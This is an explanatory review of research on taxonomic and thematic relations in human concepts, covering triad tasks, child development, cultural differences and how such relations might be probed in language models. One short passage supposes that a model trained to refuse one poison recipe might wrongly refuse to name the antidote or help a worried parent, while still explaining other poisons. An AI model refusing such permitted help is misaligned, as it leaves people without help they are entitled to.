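# Thematic association and taxonomic kind in learned concepts, and whether the difference matters for AI safety

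## Two ways in which things can be related

In the psychology of concepts, a taxonomic relation links things of the same kind, and a thematic relation links things that play complementary parts in the same event or setting. A dog and a wolf are taxonomically related because both are canids, and they share fur, four legs and most of their anatomy. A dog and a leash look nothing alike, but they are thematically related because the leash restrains the dog on a walk. Psychologists have long used this distinction, and researchers who build computer models of language use it too, because a program that learns words from text can pick up either relation. The distinction may matter for AI safety because a language model that has learned a fact or a rule about one thing might extend it along either relation, just as a person who learns something new about dogs might extend it to wolves or to leashes.

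A taxonomic relation is based on shared features, such as having fur. A thematic relation needs no shared features. *Asymmetric Underlying Mechanisms of Relation-Based and Property-Based Noun–Noun Conceptual Combination* gives the example of dog and leash, which have no perceptual or conceptual feature in common but are connected by the theme of walking. Taxonomic relations also form a hierarchy, from animal through mammal and dog to golden retriever, but experimenters often use only pairs from the same level, two members of one category such as dog and wolf.

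*The Tug of War between Taxonomic and Thematic Relations in Young Toddlers* (Plunkett and Angulo-Chavira, 2025) includes a small grid adapted from a review, *Taxonomic and Thematic Semantic Systems* (Mirman, Landrigan and Britt, 2017). Items in the same column are the same kind of thing, and items in the same row occur in the same events.

| Animal | Food | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | Bone | Leash |
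| Horse | Apple | Saddle |
| Mouse | Cheese | Trap |

Two things can be related in both ways or in neither. A sheepdog and a sheep are related taxonomically because both are mammals, and thematically because one herds the other. A dog and a teapot are related in neither way. Foods are often related in both. *Different influences on lexical priming for integrative, thematic, and taxonomic relations* (Jones and Golonka, 2012) mentions ice cream and cake, which are both desserts and are served together at parties.

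Both relations also come in degrees, and it is hard to find pairs that have only one of them. In *Co-activation of Taxonomic and Thematic Relations in Spoken Word Comprehension*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2019) chose one taxonomic partner and one thematic partner for each of 36 words (for "ear", a tooth and a phone), keeping each as low as possible on the other relation. People then rated the pairs from 1 to 7. The taxonomic partners scored 6.1 for being of the same kind, but still 3.5 for sharing events. The thematic partners scored 5.2 for sharing events and 4.1 for being of the same kind, while unrelated items scored below 1.5 on both. Some of this overlap may come from raters marking up any pair that feels connected. Either way, a "taxonomic pair" in an experiment is usually only mostly taxonomic.

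### What the two relations are not

Word association is the tendency of one word to bring another to mind, whatever the relation between them. Psychologists measure it by giving people a cue word and recording the word they answer with. Jones and Golonka report that in one large set of these responses, nearly 82% of people answered "day" with "night". Examples from Plunkett and Angulo-Chavira show that words related taxonomically or thematically may or may not be associated, and that words related in neither way can be. Dog and cat are the same kind of thing and are associated. Pig and horse are also the same kind of thing, but people rarely if ever give one in answer to the other. Among thematic pairs, dog and bone are associated but party and music are not. Couch and potato are associated because of the English phrase "couch potato", although they are neither the same kind of thing nor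 thematically related.

Confusing association with thematic relation can distort an experiment's results. In priming studies, people recognise a word faster when a related word comes just before it. Jones and Golonka describe a 2008 study by Sachs and colleagues in which priming sped recognition by 57 milliseconds for thematic pairs such as car and garage, and by 39 for taxonomic pairs such as car and bus. Sachs and colleagues attributed the difference to the greater salience of thematic relations, but they had not controlled for association. When Jones and Golonka used only weakly associated pairs, priming was about equally strong for both relations.

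Part–whole relations are another related case. A tail is part of a dog but not a kind of dog, and what is true of dogs in general (they breathe, they have mothers) need not be true of their tails. A tail is also not a separate participant in some event with the dog, as a leash is. Jones and Golonka classify pairs such as cherry and pit, or tricycle and pedals, as what they call integrative relations, where two concepts combine into a single thing.

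Ad hoc categories, which people make up to serve a goal, differ from both thematic relations and taxonomic categories. Barsalou (2026), in *Ad Hoc Categories*, gives the example of things to save from a fire, such as children, pets and family heirlooms. These can look thematically related because they have so little in common, but they all play the same role in the plan, as things worth carrying out, whereas a dog and a leash play different roles in a walk. Ad hoc categories differ from taxonomic ones in what makes a member a good example. A robin is a good example of a bird because it resembles other birds, while a good example of a food to eat on a diet is one close to the ideal of zero calories, even if hardly any food reaches it. The border between ad hoc and taxonomic categories is not sharp. Barsalou argues that "food" itself began as an ad hoc category, grouping plants, animals and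 baked goods because people can eat them, and that everyday use has since fixed it in the language.

Thematic roles in linguistics share little with thematic relations except the name (some linguists even call the roles "thematic relations"). A thematic role is the part a noun phrase plays with respect to a verb in a particular sentence. In "the dog chewed the bone", the dog is the agent, the one who acts, and the bone is the patient, the thing acted on. In "the bone choked the dog", the roles are reversed. The thematic relation between dogs and bones is the same in both sentences, because it is part of what people know about dogs and bones.

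### Different features and different processing

Mirman, Landrigan and Britt proposed two principles that could separate taxonomic and thematic relations in the mind. The first is that the two kinds of relation depend on different features of the things related. The second is that the mind uses a different operation to extract each kind of relation.

Plunkett and Angulo-Chavira specify which features matter in the features principle. In the account they set out, taxonomic relations depend mostly on colour and shape, and thematic relations depend mostly on action and location. For example, a dog and a wolf have similar outlines and coats, while a dog and a leash share a location and movement when they go round the park together.

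This division is probably too sharp. *The role of action representations in thematic object relations* lists living on the savanna among the features that zebras and lions share as members of a category, although that is a fact about location. *The Nature and Neural Correlates of Semantic Association versus Conceptual Similarity* makes a more general objection. People learn about a croissant's buttery smell, which looks like a feature, in the same way as they learn about the coffee beside it, which looks like an associate. Both are outside the croissant, and people have met both alongside croissants many times. On this view, everything people know about a concept co-occurs with it to some degree. Pieces of knowledge differ in how often they co-occur with the concept, which sense they come through, and how many other concepts share them. If that is right, features and associates are two ends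 of a range, and the features principle describes a tendency.

The processing principle is easier to see with an example. To relate a dog to a wolf, one can recall what each is like and look for overlap. This doesn't work for a dog and a leash. To relate those, one has to recall an event, such as a walk, in which each has a role. *Neural underpinnings of thematic and taxonomic processing in indirect semantic priming* describes the two operations in similar terms, as matching attributes in the first case and retrieving and integrating context in the second.

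Some evidence suggests that people process the two relations differently. Landrigan's master's thesis, *Switching Between Taxonomic and Thematic Semantic Processing*, found that people answered more slowly when they had just judged the other relation than when they judged the same one twice in a row. This slowdown occurred in both directions, as one would expect if the judgements use different mental operations. But the operations may not differ in difficulty as such. *A Pupillometric Examination of Cognitive Control in Taxonomic and Thematic Semantic Memory* (Geller, Landrigan and Mirman, 2019) measured people's pupils, which widen with mental effort. It concluded that the need for deliberate control depends mainly on how strongly two things are related, not on which relation it is, though weak taxonomic pairs did require more control than weak thematic ones. Researchers dispute whether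 different processing also means two separate systems in the brain.

### The triad task and what a choice can show

Much of the evidence about which relation matters to people comes from the triad task. The experimenter shows one item, such as a dog, and asks which of two others goes best with it. In the classic version, one option is a taxonomic match (a wolf) and the other is a thematic match (a leash).

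A child who picks the leash every time may still know that dogs and wolves are the same kind of thing. If she knows both relations but finds walks more interesting, she will never choose the wolf, while a child who knows neither relation and guesses will choose it about half the time. The child with more taxonomic knowledge then gets the lower taxonomic score. *Strawberries and Cream*, a study of what young children know about food, ran into a version of this problem. When the two matches were set against each other, a child had an even chance of answering correctly without understanding anything, and might have picked the wrong picture simply because it was more attractive.

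A relation is available to a person who can use it when asked, and salient if it comes to mind unprompted. The forced choice measures relative salience but gives little information about availability, because choosing one option means giving up the other. When people do not have to choose, both relations can affect their behavior at once. Xu and colleagues had 25 Chinese speakers listen to a word and look at four pictures on a screen, with no other task. Between half a second and a second after the word began, about 34% of looks went to the taxonomic partner and 26% to the thematic partner, compared with 20% to each of the two unrelated pictures.

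The score also depends on the materials. Xu and colleagues note that in triad tasks the taxonomic relation tends to count for more with natural things, such as animals, and the thematic relation with things that people handle, such as tools. In *The role of action representations in thematic object relations*, participants chose the taxonomic option less often than one type of thematic partner but more often than another. A general claim that someone "prefers thematic relations" should therefore come with a list of the items used.

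A researcher can test whether someone knows a thematic or taxonomic relation by offering only one related option, so that the two kinds of relation don't compete. Plunkett and Angulo-Chavira describe triads in which the choice for "dog" is between wolf and car, or between bone and car. A person who keeps failing such triads probably doesn't know the relation, or at least cannot use it. Fenson, Vella and Kennedy (1989), in *Children's Knowledge of Thematic and Taxonomic Relations at Two Years of Age*, also tested thematic and taxonomic matches separately.

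### Looking for the relations inside a language model

A language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on a very large amount of text. The model turns each word, or fragment of a word, into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adjusts them based on the text so far. A word's vector at a given layer is the model's representation of the word at that layer. "Dog" has a different representation after "wolves, foxes and" than after "a leash for my".

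Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. One multiplies the vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the two lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 for identical directions, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. The main weakness of the cosine is that a high value indicates that two words are related, but not how. Suppose a model had only two numbers for each word, one that is high for canids and one that is high for things involved in walks. If dog is (3, 3), wolf is (4, 0) and leash is (0, 4), the cosine of dog and wolf is 12 / (4.24 × 4), or 0.71, and so is the cosine of dog and leash.

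The problem occurs with real vectors too. Jones and Golonka took cosines for 78 thematic and 85 taxonomic word pairs from Latent Semantic Analysis, an older method that builds word vectors from the passages in which words occur. The average cosines of the two sets did not differ reliably. *Through the Looking Glass*, which compares language models with people's eye movements, accordingly warns against using a single measure of "semantic similarity" for both taxonomic pairs, such as dog and cat, and thematic pairs, such as knife and cutting board.

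A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's representations. They might collect the vectors for a few hundred words, label each word as an animal or not, fit the classifier, and then test it on new words. If it does well, the information is decodable, meaning that it can be read from the representation, but the model may not use it. Information is used if changing it changes what the model does. To test for this, researchers have to change the vector and observe the output.

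A probe tests for something the researcher has chosen in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite each of a model's representations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, often of many thousands. These entries are also called features, but here the word means a direction in the model's vectors, not a property such as having fur. Researchers work out what an SAE feature stands for by looking at the texts on which it is active. A feature that responded to dogs, wolves and foxes would look taxonomic, while one that responded to dogs, leashes and parks would look thematic.

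### From relations to new cases

The first question is whether learned concepts, in people and in language models, encode thematic relations, taxonomic relations, or both. If they encode both, it matters which one the person or model is using on a given occasion.

The other question is whether this changes what a person or a model infers about new cases. Supporting such inferences is a large part of what concepts are for. In *What we mean when we say semantic* (Reilly, Shain and colleagues, 2024), 52 researchers voted on a definition of "concept", and 98% endorsed one on which concepts allow people to generalise without explicitly learning about every new instance. Psychologists study this as property induction, in which people extend a new property from one thing or category to another. If dogs carry a certain gene, wolves probably carry it too, but a leash does not. If the family dog has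 fleas, its bed and blanket are more likely to have them than a wolf is.

The same question applies to rules. Suppose developers train a model to refuse to explain how to make one particular poison. If the refusal spreads by kind, the model should also refuse to explain how to make other poisons. If it spreads to things involved in the same events, the model might refuse to name the antidote, or to tell a worried parent whom to call, and still explain how to make a poison that was not in its training.

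## How children come to use both relations

For many years, developmental psychologists held that young children organise their concepts by thematic relations and shift to taxonomic relations only later. *Development of Conceptual Flexibility in Intuitive Biology*, a 2020 paper on how children think about living things, explains why this seemed plausible. A child sees a dog and its leash together, and sees one pull on the other, while the link between a dog and a wolf depends on less obvious properties. Thematic relations therefore seemed concrete and a little primitive, while taxonomic relations seemed abstract and logical.

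Smiley and Brown's 1979 picture-matching study is a standard citation for the shift from thematic to taxonomic matching. Preschoolers and first-graders mostly chose the thematic match, while fifth-graders and college students mostly chose the taxonomic one. But elderly participants preferred thematic matches again, which is odd if taxonomic thinking simply comes with maturity. When asked about the option they had passed over, most participants, including young children, could explain how it was related too. So the study mainly shows a change in which relation was salient, and gives little reason to think that taxonomic relations were unavailable to the younger children.

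### What a new noun does

Most common nouns name kinds, so "dog" covers poodles and terriers but not leashes. If young children's concepts were thematic, a child who heard "dog" while watching a dog gnaw a bone might well think the word covered the bone too. Children rarely make this mistake. To explain this, Markman and Hutchinson (1984) suggested that children assume a new noun refers to things of the same kind, even if they are otherwise more interested in how things interact.

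Researchers tested whether hearing a noun leads children to choose by kind, using triads of a target, a taxonomic match and a thematic match. Two- and three-year-olds got close taxonomic matches. For a police car, the taxonomic match was another sort of car and the thematic match was a policeman. Some children had to find another one like the target, while others heard a made-up noun for the target and had to find another thing with that name. They chose the taxonomic match 59% of the time without the noun and 83% with it. Four- and five-year-olds got harder triads, in which the taxonomic match shared only a broad category with the target, such as a pig for a cow, with milk as the thematic match. They chose the taxonomic match 25% of the time without the noun and 65% with it.

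Children can't learn anything about cows and pigs from a made-up word, so those who chose the pig after hearing the noun must already have known that the two animals are alike in some way. The 25% is therefore a poor measure of what four-year-olds know.

The wording of the question affects which option children choose, even without a new noun. Researchers in Brazil showed children and adults a picture, such as a bee, and offered honey and a butterfly as the options. Asked which picture "looked like" the bee, every age group chose the taxonomic option more often. When asked which one "went best with" the bee, all but the youngest group chose the thematic option more often, and the youngest children did not answer consistently. The first question is leading, since butterflies look more like bees than honey does. The adults' answers to the "went best with" question are more informative, because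 people who had stopped using thematic relations in childhood would not keep choosing honey. Greenfield and Scott (1986), in *Young Children's Preference for Complementary Pairs*, had also argued against the idea that children shift to a taxonomic preference.

It is less clear whether children who hear a new noun look for something of the same kind or something that looks similar. A pig is the same kind of thing as a cow, but it also looks more like a cow than milk does. Imai, Gentner and Uchida (1994) separated the two by adding an option that resembled the target only in shape. When the target was a birthday cake, children could choose a pie (same kind), a present (thematically related) or a hat (similar shape). Young children who heard a new noun chose the present less often, but they often chose the hat instead of the pie. Defenders of the taxonomic view reply that the method of such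 experiments produces the preference for shape.

Gentner and Namy (1999) taught four-year-olds a made-up noun, "blicket", for something from a familiar category such as fruit, then had them choose between a banana, which is also a fruit, and a balloon, which looked more like the original. Children who had heard the word used for one fruit were equally likely to choose either. Children who had heard it used for several fruits were more likely to choose the banana, even when each of those fruits looked more like the balloon. Thibaut and Witt (2023) list other experiments in which comparing examples helped infants, children and adults to generalise. A noun seems to turn children away from thematic relations fairly reliably, but they may need several examples before they extend it by kind instead of shape.

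### Where toddlers look

Eye tracking demands much less of toddlers than triads, which require a child to understand a question and settle on one answer. In *Spoken-word recognition in 2-year-olds*, Chow, Aimola Davies and Plunkett took the four-picture method that Xu and colleagues used with adults and adapted it for children aged 24 to 30 months. If a toddler hears "dog", sees no dog, and looks at a bone longer than at a cup, she probably connects dogs with bones.

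Plunkett and Angulo-Chavira used eye tracking to compare taxonomic and thematic relations in young toddlers. When an object was named, the toddlers looked at objects related to it in either way. They responded faster to taxonomically related objects, but thematically related objects held their attention for longer. Which relation seems stronger therefore depends on whether researchers measure speed or sustained attention.

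The difference in speed may partly reflect appearance, because a toddler who hears "dog" could easily look at a wolf by mistake, but not at a bone. The order can also vary. Plunkett and Angulo-Chavira describe an experiment by Kalénine and colleagues (2012) in which adults tended to look at thematic partners earlier, particularly when the objects were artefacts or things people handle.

Ragó, Varga and Szabo (2023), in *Stable organization of the early lexical-semantic network*, tested Hungarian toddlers at 18 and 24 months. At both ages, the toddlers looked longer at related pictures than at unrelated ones. The 18-month-olds looked longer at taxonomic partners than at thematic ones, while the 24-month-olds did the opposite, so any shift was from taxonomic to thematic. Ragó and colleagues suggest that toddlers learn thematic relations through experience with objects, which they gain as they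 move around and handle more things.

This result is too weak to show that the old shift runs in reverse. Ragó and colleagues tested only 47 toddlers, about half of them born several weeks early, and the difference between the ages was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). They also tested taxonomic relations mostly with animals, and thematic relations with objects such as clothes and furniture, so the younger toddlers may just have liked looking at animals.

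Toddlers seem to have some grasp of both relations by about age two, but the evidence for younger children is mixed. *Lexical Leveraging in Novel Word Learning* (Yuile, Kueser and colleagues, 2025) notes that related words reliably prime each other in 24-month-olds, but only in some experiments with 21-month-olds.

Children who know some relations of each type still lack much of what adults know. To avoid the problems of earlier methods, including the forced choice, Unger, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Developmental Changes in the Semantic Organization*, asked participants to arrange items in space so that related items were close together, which gives a degree of relatedness for every pair. Children first recognised links between things that were related both taxonomically and thematically, and later recognised links that rested on only one of the relations. This pattern differs from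 a shift from one type of relation to the other. It also suggests that a young child's success with an ordinary taxonomic pair, such as two farm animals, may depend partly on the animals appearing in the same settings.

### Learning kinds from words heard together

Toddlers could learn some taxonomic relations by looking, since dogs and wolves look alike, and others from what adults tell them. Hearing which words occur together may also teach them taxonomic relations as well as thematic ones, because people often mention things of the same kind together, such as cows, horses and pigs in a conversation about a farm, or eggs and cereal at breakfast.

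When talking to children, adults sometimes even combine the names of two similar things into one phrase, such as "bunny rabbit", "puppy dog" or "kitty cat". This complicates a famous result. In 1986, Gelman and Markman reported that preschoolers extend new properties to things of the same kind. In one of their experiments, children who learned something about a "bunny" extended it to a "rabbit", although the pictures alone did not indicate the answer. The children might have been reasoning from kinds, but they might also have chosen the rabbit because one word brought the other to mind.

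In 2011, Fisher, Matlen and Godwin compared word pairs that usually occur together in speech to children with pairs that are just as close in meaning but rarely occur together, such as alligator and crocodile. Four-year-olds extended a property from one thing to another of the same kind 74% of the time when the words usually occur together, but only 51% of the time when they rarely do, which is no better than guessing. The children knew the words, since they scored 99% on a vocabulary test for both sets, and adults almost always made the expected inference with either set. In a follow-up, every four-year-old could say that a sheep is a lamb's mother, but they extended a property from one to the other only half the time.

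This comparison could not show that hearing the words together was the cause, because rabbits may differ from crocodiles in other ways that matter to a four-year-old. Matlen, Fisher and Godwin (2015) therefore created the co-occurrence themselves in *The influence of label co-occurrence and semantic similarity on children’s inductive generalization*.

They chose four pairs of words that are close in meaning and familiar to children, but that adults are unlikely to say together to a child: dolphin and whale, sofa and couch, mountain and hill, glove and mitten. Four-year-olds coloured pictures while a recording played for 7.5 minutes. One group heard each pair 75 times. A second group heard every word equally often but never next to its partner, so "dolphin" came with "hill", "mitten" or "couch". A third group heard no recording.

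The children then played a guessing game with three closed doors. The experimenter told them that a dolphin was behind one door, and a whale and a seal were behind the other two. The experimenter said that the dolphin had "omat" inside and asked which of the other animals had it too. The children never saw the animals, so they could not judge by appearance.

Children who had heard the pairs together chose the whale, or the equivalent in the other triads, 67% of the time. Children who had heard the same words in other combinations did so 55% of the time, and children who had heard nothing did so 53% of the time. Neither of these two groups did reliably better than guessing. The training therefore added about one such choice over the game's eight questions. Even that gain is surprising, because the recording contained no information about dolphins or whales. The exact size of the effect is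 uncertain, because each group had only about 20 children and there were only four pairs of words.

The effect has two possible explanations. One is simple word association, in which "dolphin" now brought "whale" to mind and the children said "whale" without thinking about what kind of animal it was. The other is that hearing the words together strengthened a similarity in meaning that the children already partly grasped, and they used this similarity to make the inference.

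Matlen and colleagues tested these explanations in a second experiment. They first repeated the original comparison and got a similar result, 69% with paired words against 57% with no training. Another group heard pairs that were less similar in meaning, such as seal and whale, or chair and couch. These children then learned that a seal had the new property, and had to choose between the whale, which they had heard paired with "seal", and the dolphin, which they had not. Neither animal is a much better match for a seal, so word association should have led children to choose the whale more often. But they chose the trained word only 49% of the time. With 16 children in this group, the true rate could be as high as about 58%, but an effect as large as the one for the closer pairs is unlikely.

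This is fairly good evidence against the word-association explanation. It is weaker evidence that co-occurrence can never create a basis for inference. Matlen and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might have had an effect, and children hear real word pairs over years, not minutes. The "dissimilar" words were also not very dissimilar. Adults' ratings of pairs like these averaged 4.2 on a seven-point similarity scale, compared with 5.9 for the close pairs. None of the pairs was purely thematic, as dog and leash are, so the experiment does not show what children would infer after hearing such words together.

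Hearing two names together also can't account for most taxonomic knowledge, because adults know that many things are of the same kind without having often heard their names together. Savic, Unger and Sloutsky (2023) studied a less direct route. If a child hears "juicy apple" one day and "juicy pear" another, she can link "juicy" with "apple" because the words occurred together (first-order co-occurrence). She can also link "apple" with "pear" because both occurred with "juicy", even if she has never heard them together (second-order similarity). Computer models learn from second-order similarity too.

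Savic and colleagues tested whether children aged four to eight, and adults, could form direct links and links through a shared neighbour. The ability to form direct links developed earlier. They argue that this lag may explain why children learn associative links early and taxonomic links more gradually. This account fits an earlier finding by Unger, Savic and Sloutsky (2020) that co-occurrence influenced how both children and adults organise word meanings, while the influence of taxonomic relations grew with age.

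If this is right, the old idea of a shift is partly true. Children start out with some taxonomic relations, but others may take longer to learn because they depend on comparing the contexts of words heard at different times. This is compatible with the toddlers' quick looks at taxonomic partners. The things in a toddler's picture books often look alike and come up together, so a toddler can learn that they are related without comparing contexts.

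### Whether early kinds are more than appearances

Toddlers respond to taxonomic relations, and preschoolers use them when a new noun makes them relevant, so the strong version of the shift, in which young children lack these relations, is hard to maintain. Children use them more flexibly and widely as they get older. Adults extended a property from an alligator to a crocodile about as readily as from a bunny to a rabbit, while most four-year-olds did so consistently only for pairs like bunny and rabbit. The older participants in the Brazilian triads also changed their choice to suit the question, which the youngest did not do reliably.

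A young child who treats two squirrels alike may be responding only to how similar they look, rather than thinking of them as members of a kind. The 2018 paper *Ontological Constraints in Children's Inductive Inferences* describes a debate between two camps that both accept that appearance influences children's inferences. On the "early knowledge" view, even very young children also draw on what they know about categories, including properties they can't see. On the "perceptual" view, children rely on appearance alone until about age six and only then begin to reason from categories.

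Gelman and Markman's experiments are the main evidence that young children know about kinds. In one, preschoolers learned that a brown squirrel had some hidden property and had to decide whether a brown rabbit or a grey squirrel shared it. They chose the animal of the same kind more often than chance. But the experimenters had told them which animals were squirrels, and Sloutsky and Fisher proposed that this explained their choices. On their account, a child adds up all the similarities she perceives, including similarities in how the animals' names sound. Two animals both called "squirrel" therefore seem more alike to her, just as they would if they had the same tail. She can then make the right inference without understanding that the word names a kind.

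Godwin and Fisher (2015), in *Inductive generalization with familiar categories*, tried to test the two accounts without naming the objects. They showed 57 children aged three to five detailed pictures of familiar things, such as a balloon, another balloon of a different shape and colour, and a lollipop with the same shape and colour as the first balloon. The experimenter used a made-up word to say what the first balloon was made of, then asked which of the other two was made of the same stuff. The results were a problem for the view that children reason from kinds from the start, because the three-year-olds did not reliably choose the object of the same kind. They were also a problem for the view that only appearance counts, because no age group preferred the lookalike.

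In a second experiment, Godwin and Fisher labelled the pictures. Some children heard the names of kinds, with both birds called "bird". Others heard descriptions, with the first bird and its lookalike both called "brown". The descriptions affected the choices of children of every age, but the names of kinds had no effect on the three-year-olds. If young children took nouns to be markers of kind, "bird" should have helped them more than "brown" did. This is consistent with Markman and Hutchinson's result because the tasks were different. Markman and Hutchinson asked children to work out what a new word covered, while Godwin and Fisher asked them to decide which things shared a hidden property. Children could use a noun to find more things with the same name before they realise that those things are likely to be alike inside.

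Some of the best recent evidence on the other side comes from Yuile and colleagues, who taught 135 two-year-olds the names of unfamiliar animals (such as a tapir and a hedgehog), drinks, fruits and vehicles. Toddlers learned a new name better when they already knew more words from its category, even after the researchers accounted for perceptual features. Those features gave extra help only to toddlers with smaller vocabularies. Yuile and colleagues conclude that structured taxonomic knowledge predicts word learning at this age better than perceptual information does.

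Their measure of perceptual information, however, was the number of perceptual features an item has: nine for the tapir, such as four legs and a tail, and six for the hedgehog. This count does not measure how much the item looks like things the toddler already knows. A toddler who knows the words for cows, pigs and horses knows many animals that look something like a tapir, and that resemblance could have helped her learn the new name even if she did not know that they were all the same kind of thing.

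## How people differ, and how the inference decides the relation

Most adults can use both relations, but they differ in which one they choose when they have to pick. Asked to match a bee with either honey or a fly, some people nearly always pick honey, and others nearly always pick the fly. Culture and the language of the test can also affect the choice. When people infer something new about the bee, the relation they use also depends on the property they are inferring.

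### Adults who prefer one relation

In ten experiments, Lin and Murphy (2001, *Thematic relations in adults' concepts*) found that thematic relations influenced how adults sorted things, what they inferred about them, and how they judged category membership, when those relations were meaningful and salient. Many people consistently put a camel with an antelope, but a substantial number consistently put it with a desert. These results challenged the old idea of a shift in childhood, which implied that adults sort things by kind.

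An average of 50% thematic choices could mean that everyone is undecided, or that half the people always choose one way and half the other. To find out which, Simmons and Estes (2008), in *Individual differences in the perception of similarity and difference*, gave 35 American students 30 of Lin and Murphy's triads and asked which option was more similar to the target. They counted a student as having a preference if she chose the same type of option at least 21 times, which someone guessing would do only about 4% of the time. By this standard, 77% of the students had a preference.

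Simmons and Estes ran several more versions and also describe a similar task that Gentner and Brem gave to 702 people in 1999. The table shows how people divided when asked about similarity.

| Version | People | Mostly taxonomic | No clear preference | Mostly thematic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentner and Brem's task | 702 | 48% | 41% | 11% |
| Which is "most similar to" the target | 35 | 31% | 23% | 46% |
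| Which is most "like" the target | 35 | 31% | 12% | 57% |
| Similarity and difference judged about 20 minutes apart | 55 | 55% | 7% | 38% |
| Similarity and difference judged one after the other | 32 | 62% | 13% | 25% |
| Ratings of one pair at a time | 35 | 40% | 37% | 23% |

Both preferences appeared in every version, but the share of people who mostly chose thematically ranged from 11% to 57%. Some of this variation is chance, since most of the samples were small, and some probably comes from differences in procedure. So it is fairly certain that both sorts of people exist, but unclear how common each is.

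The students were probably not just repeating their first answer to seem consistent. If they had been, those who started with a triad that most people answer thematically would have made more thematic choices later, and they did not.

Their judgements were not perfectly stable, however. The 55 students who judged similarity and difference about 20 minutes apart picked the same option, usually the thematic one, as both more similar and more different on a third of the trials. Simmons and Estes take this to mean that thematic relations count for more when people judge similarity than when they judge difference. When the two questions came one after the other, every student who tended to pick one kind of option as more similar tended to pick the other kind as more different.

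A thematic preference does not show that someone has a weak grasp of kinds. In the last version in the table, students rated the similarity of two things from 1 to 7 instead of having to choose. "Dungeon" was paired once with "basement" (taxonomic) and once with "torture" (thematic). Simmons and Estes had matched the two types of pair for how strongly the words are associated and how often they occur together. All the students gave the taxonomic pairs roughly the same ratings, but they disagreed about the thematic pairs, which some rated above the taxonomic ones and others rated below.

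In these ratings, students were more likely to have a thematic preference if they said they enjoyed hard thinking less, or if they agreed that two things are similar when they occur in the same scenario. These two traits were unrelated, so Simmons and Estes suggest that some people answer thematically because they do not think much about the question, while others believe that thematic relations are part of similarity. This explanation is tentative because there were only 35 students.

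If a preference reflects something lasting about a person's knowledge, it should also appear when nobody asks her to compare anything, which eye tracking can test. In *A Tale of Two Semantic Systems* (Mirman, Walker and Graziano, 2011), 15 older adults looked at four pictures, heard a word and clicked on the picture it named. One of the other pictures was sometimes a taxonomic partner of the named object and sometimes a thematic partner. Looking at the partner did not help with the task, but people looked at both types more than at unrelated pictures. The effect was larger for taxonomic partners and peaked earlier, about 900 milliseconds after the word began, compared with 1,100 for thematic ones.

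Mirman and Graziano (2011), in *Individual differences in the strength of taxonomic versus thematic relations*, compared people's eye movements while listening with their choices in a separate similarity task. Those who responded relatively more to taxonomic partners while listening also tended to choose taxonomic options. Mirman and Graziano concluded that people differ in the relative strength of their taxonomic and thematic knowledge. In a blog post about the study, Mirman (2012) instead wrote that taxonomic relations are more salient for some people and thematic relations for others. The salience interpretation fits the evidence better, because neither task tests how well people can use the relation they favour less.

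The link between eye movements and choices may not extend to other tasks. Researchers gave 50 psychology students four tasks, including triads and the eye-tracking task, and found no correlations between the tasks. A sample this size could miss a weak correlation, but it should have shown a strong general preference.

The task can also change which relation people find easier to use. *A Pupillometric Examination of Cognitive Control in Taxonomic and Thematic Semantic Memory* describes an experiment in which Landrigan and Mirman used the same materials in a triad task and an odd-one-out task. Thematic trials were easier in one task and taxonomic trials in the other.

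Even so, differences between people can affect how well they communicate. Lupyan and a colleague asked people questions such as whether a penguin is more similar to a chicken or a dolphin. Some people gave more weight to kind than others, and those who did so for animals also tended to do so for artefacts. People with different biases succeeded less often when they worked together in a communication game. These questions measure how much weight people give to kind. They are less informative about thematic relations, because a dolphin resembles a penguin in shape and habitat and does not play a complementary part in an event with it.

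### Culture and the language of the test

In 1972, Chiu showed American and Chinese children sets of three pictures, such as a man, a woman and a child, and asked which two were alike or went together. American children tended to choose the man and the woman because both are adults. Chinese children tended to choose the woman and the child because the mother takes care of the child. Nisbett and his colleagues later included such results in a broader theory that East Asians pay more attention to relationships and context, and Westerners to objects and their categories.

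Cross-cultural studies usually test each group in its own language, so a difference between groups might come from the language of the test. Ji, Zhang and Nisbett (2004), in *Is It Culture or Is It Language?*, tried to separate the effects of culture and language by testing bilinguals. They showed students ten sets of three words, such as monkey, panda and banana, and asked which two were most closely related. Each student's score was the number of thematic pairings minus the number of taxonomic pairings, from −10 to 10. The 43 European Americans took the test in English. The 250 Chinese students, some in Beijing and some at the University of Michigan, took it in either Chinese or English.

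The Americans preferred taxonomic pairings. None of the Chinese groups did, and most preferred thematic ones. Chinese students at Michigan still differed from the Americans when they took the test in English, so the language of the test can't explain the whole difference.

Language did affect the answers of some Chinese students. At Michigan, those from Mainland China averaged 4.6 when tested in Chinese but slightly below zero when tested in English. In Beijing, the averages were 3.2 in Chinese and 1.6 in English. Students from Hong Kong and Singapore gave much the same answers in either language.

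Ji and colleagues think this depends on how people learned English. Children in Hong Kong and Singapore learn it early and use it alongside Chinese in daily life, while children in Mainland China and Taiwan typically learn it later, in the classroom. For the second group, each language may prompt different habits of thought. Ability in English probably does not explain the result, since the two groups at Michigan scored almost the same on a standard English test. It also seems unlikely that the Chinese wording simply suggests thematic relations more strongly than the English, because students from Hong Kong read much the same written Chinese.

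The test materials were biased toward thematic answers, since 14 of the 30 possible pairings counted as thematic and 11 as taxonomic. A policeman, a postman and a uniform, for instance, form two thematic pairs, because the uniform goes with either man, but only one taxonomic pair. This bias applied to every group, so it probably did not create the difference between them, but it makes it hard to say how strongly any one group prefers thematic relations.

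Ji and colleagues used balanced sets, such as carrot, rabbit and eggplant, in a second study. They tested 57 students in Beijing and 59 in Hong Kong, each in both languages about two weeks apart. Language again affected the students in Beijing but not those in Hong Kong, who preferred thematic pairings in both languages. No Americans took part, so the evidence in this research for a difference between Chinese and American students comes only from the unbalanced sets.

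Later studies had mixed results. According to Maricopa's textbook *Thinking and Intelligence*, Norenzayan and colleagues (2002) found no cultural difference in categorisation between Western and East Asian participants. The textbook reports that Sears, Unsworth and Pexman (2005), in *Cultural Influences on Categorization Processes*, did find cultural differences, but that timing the task affected people's choices.

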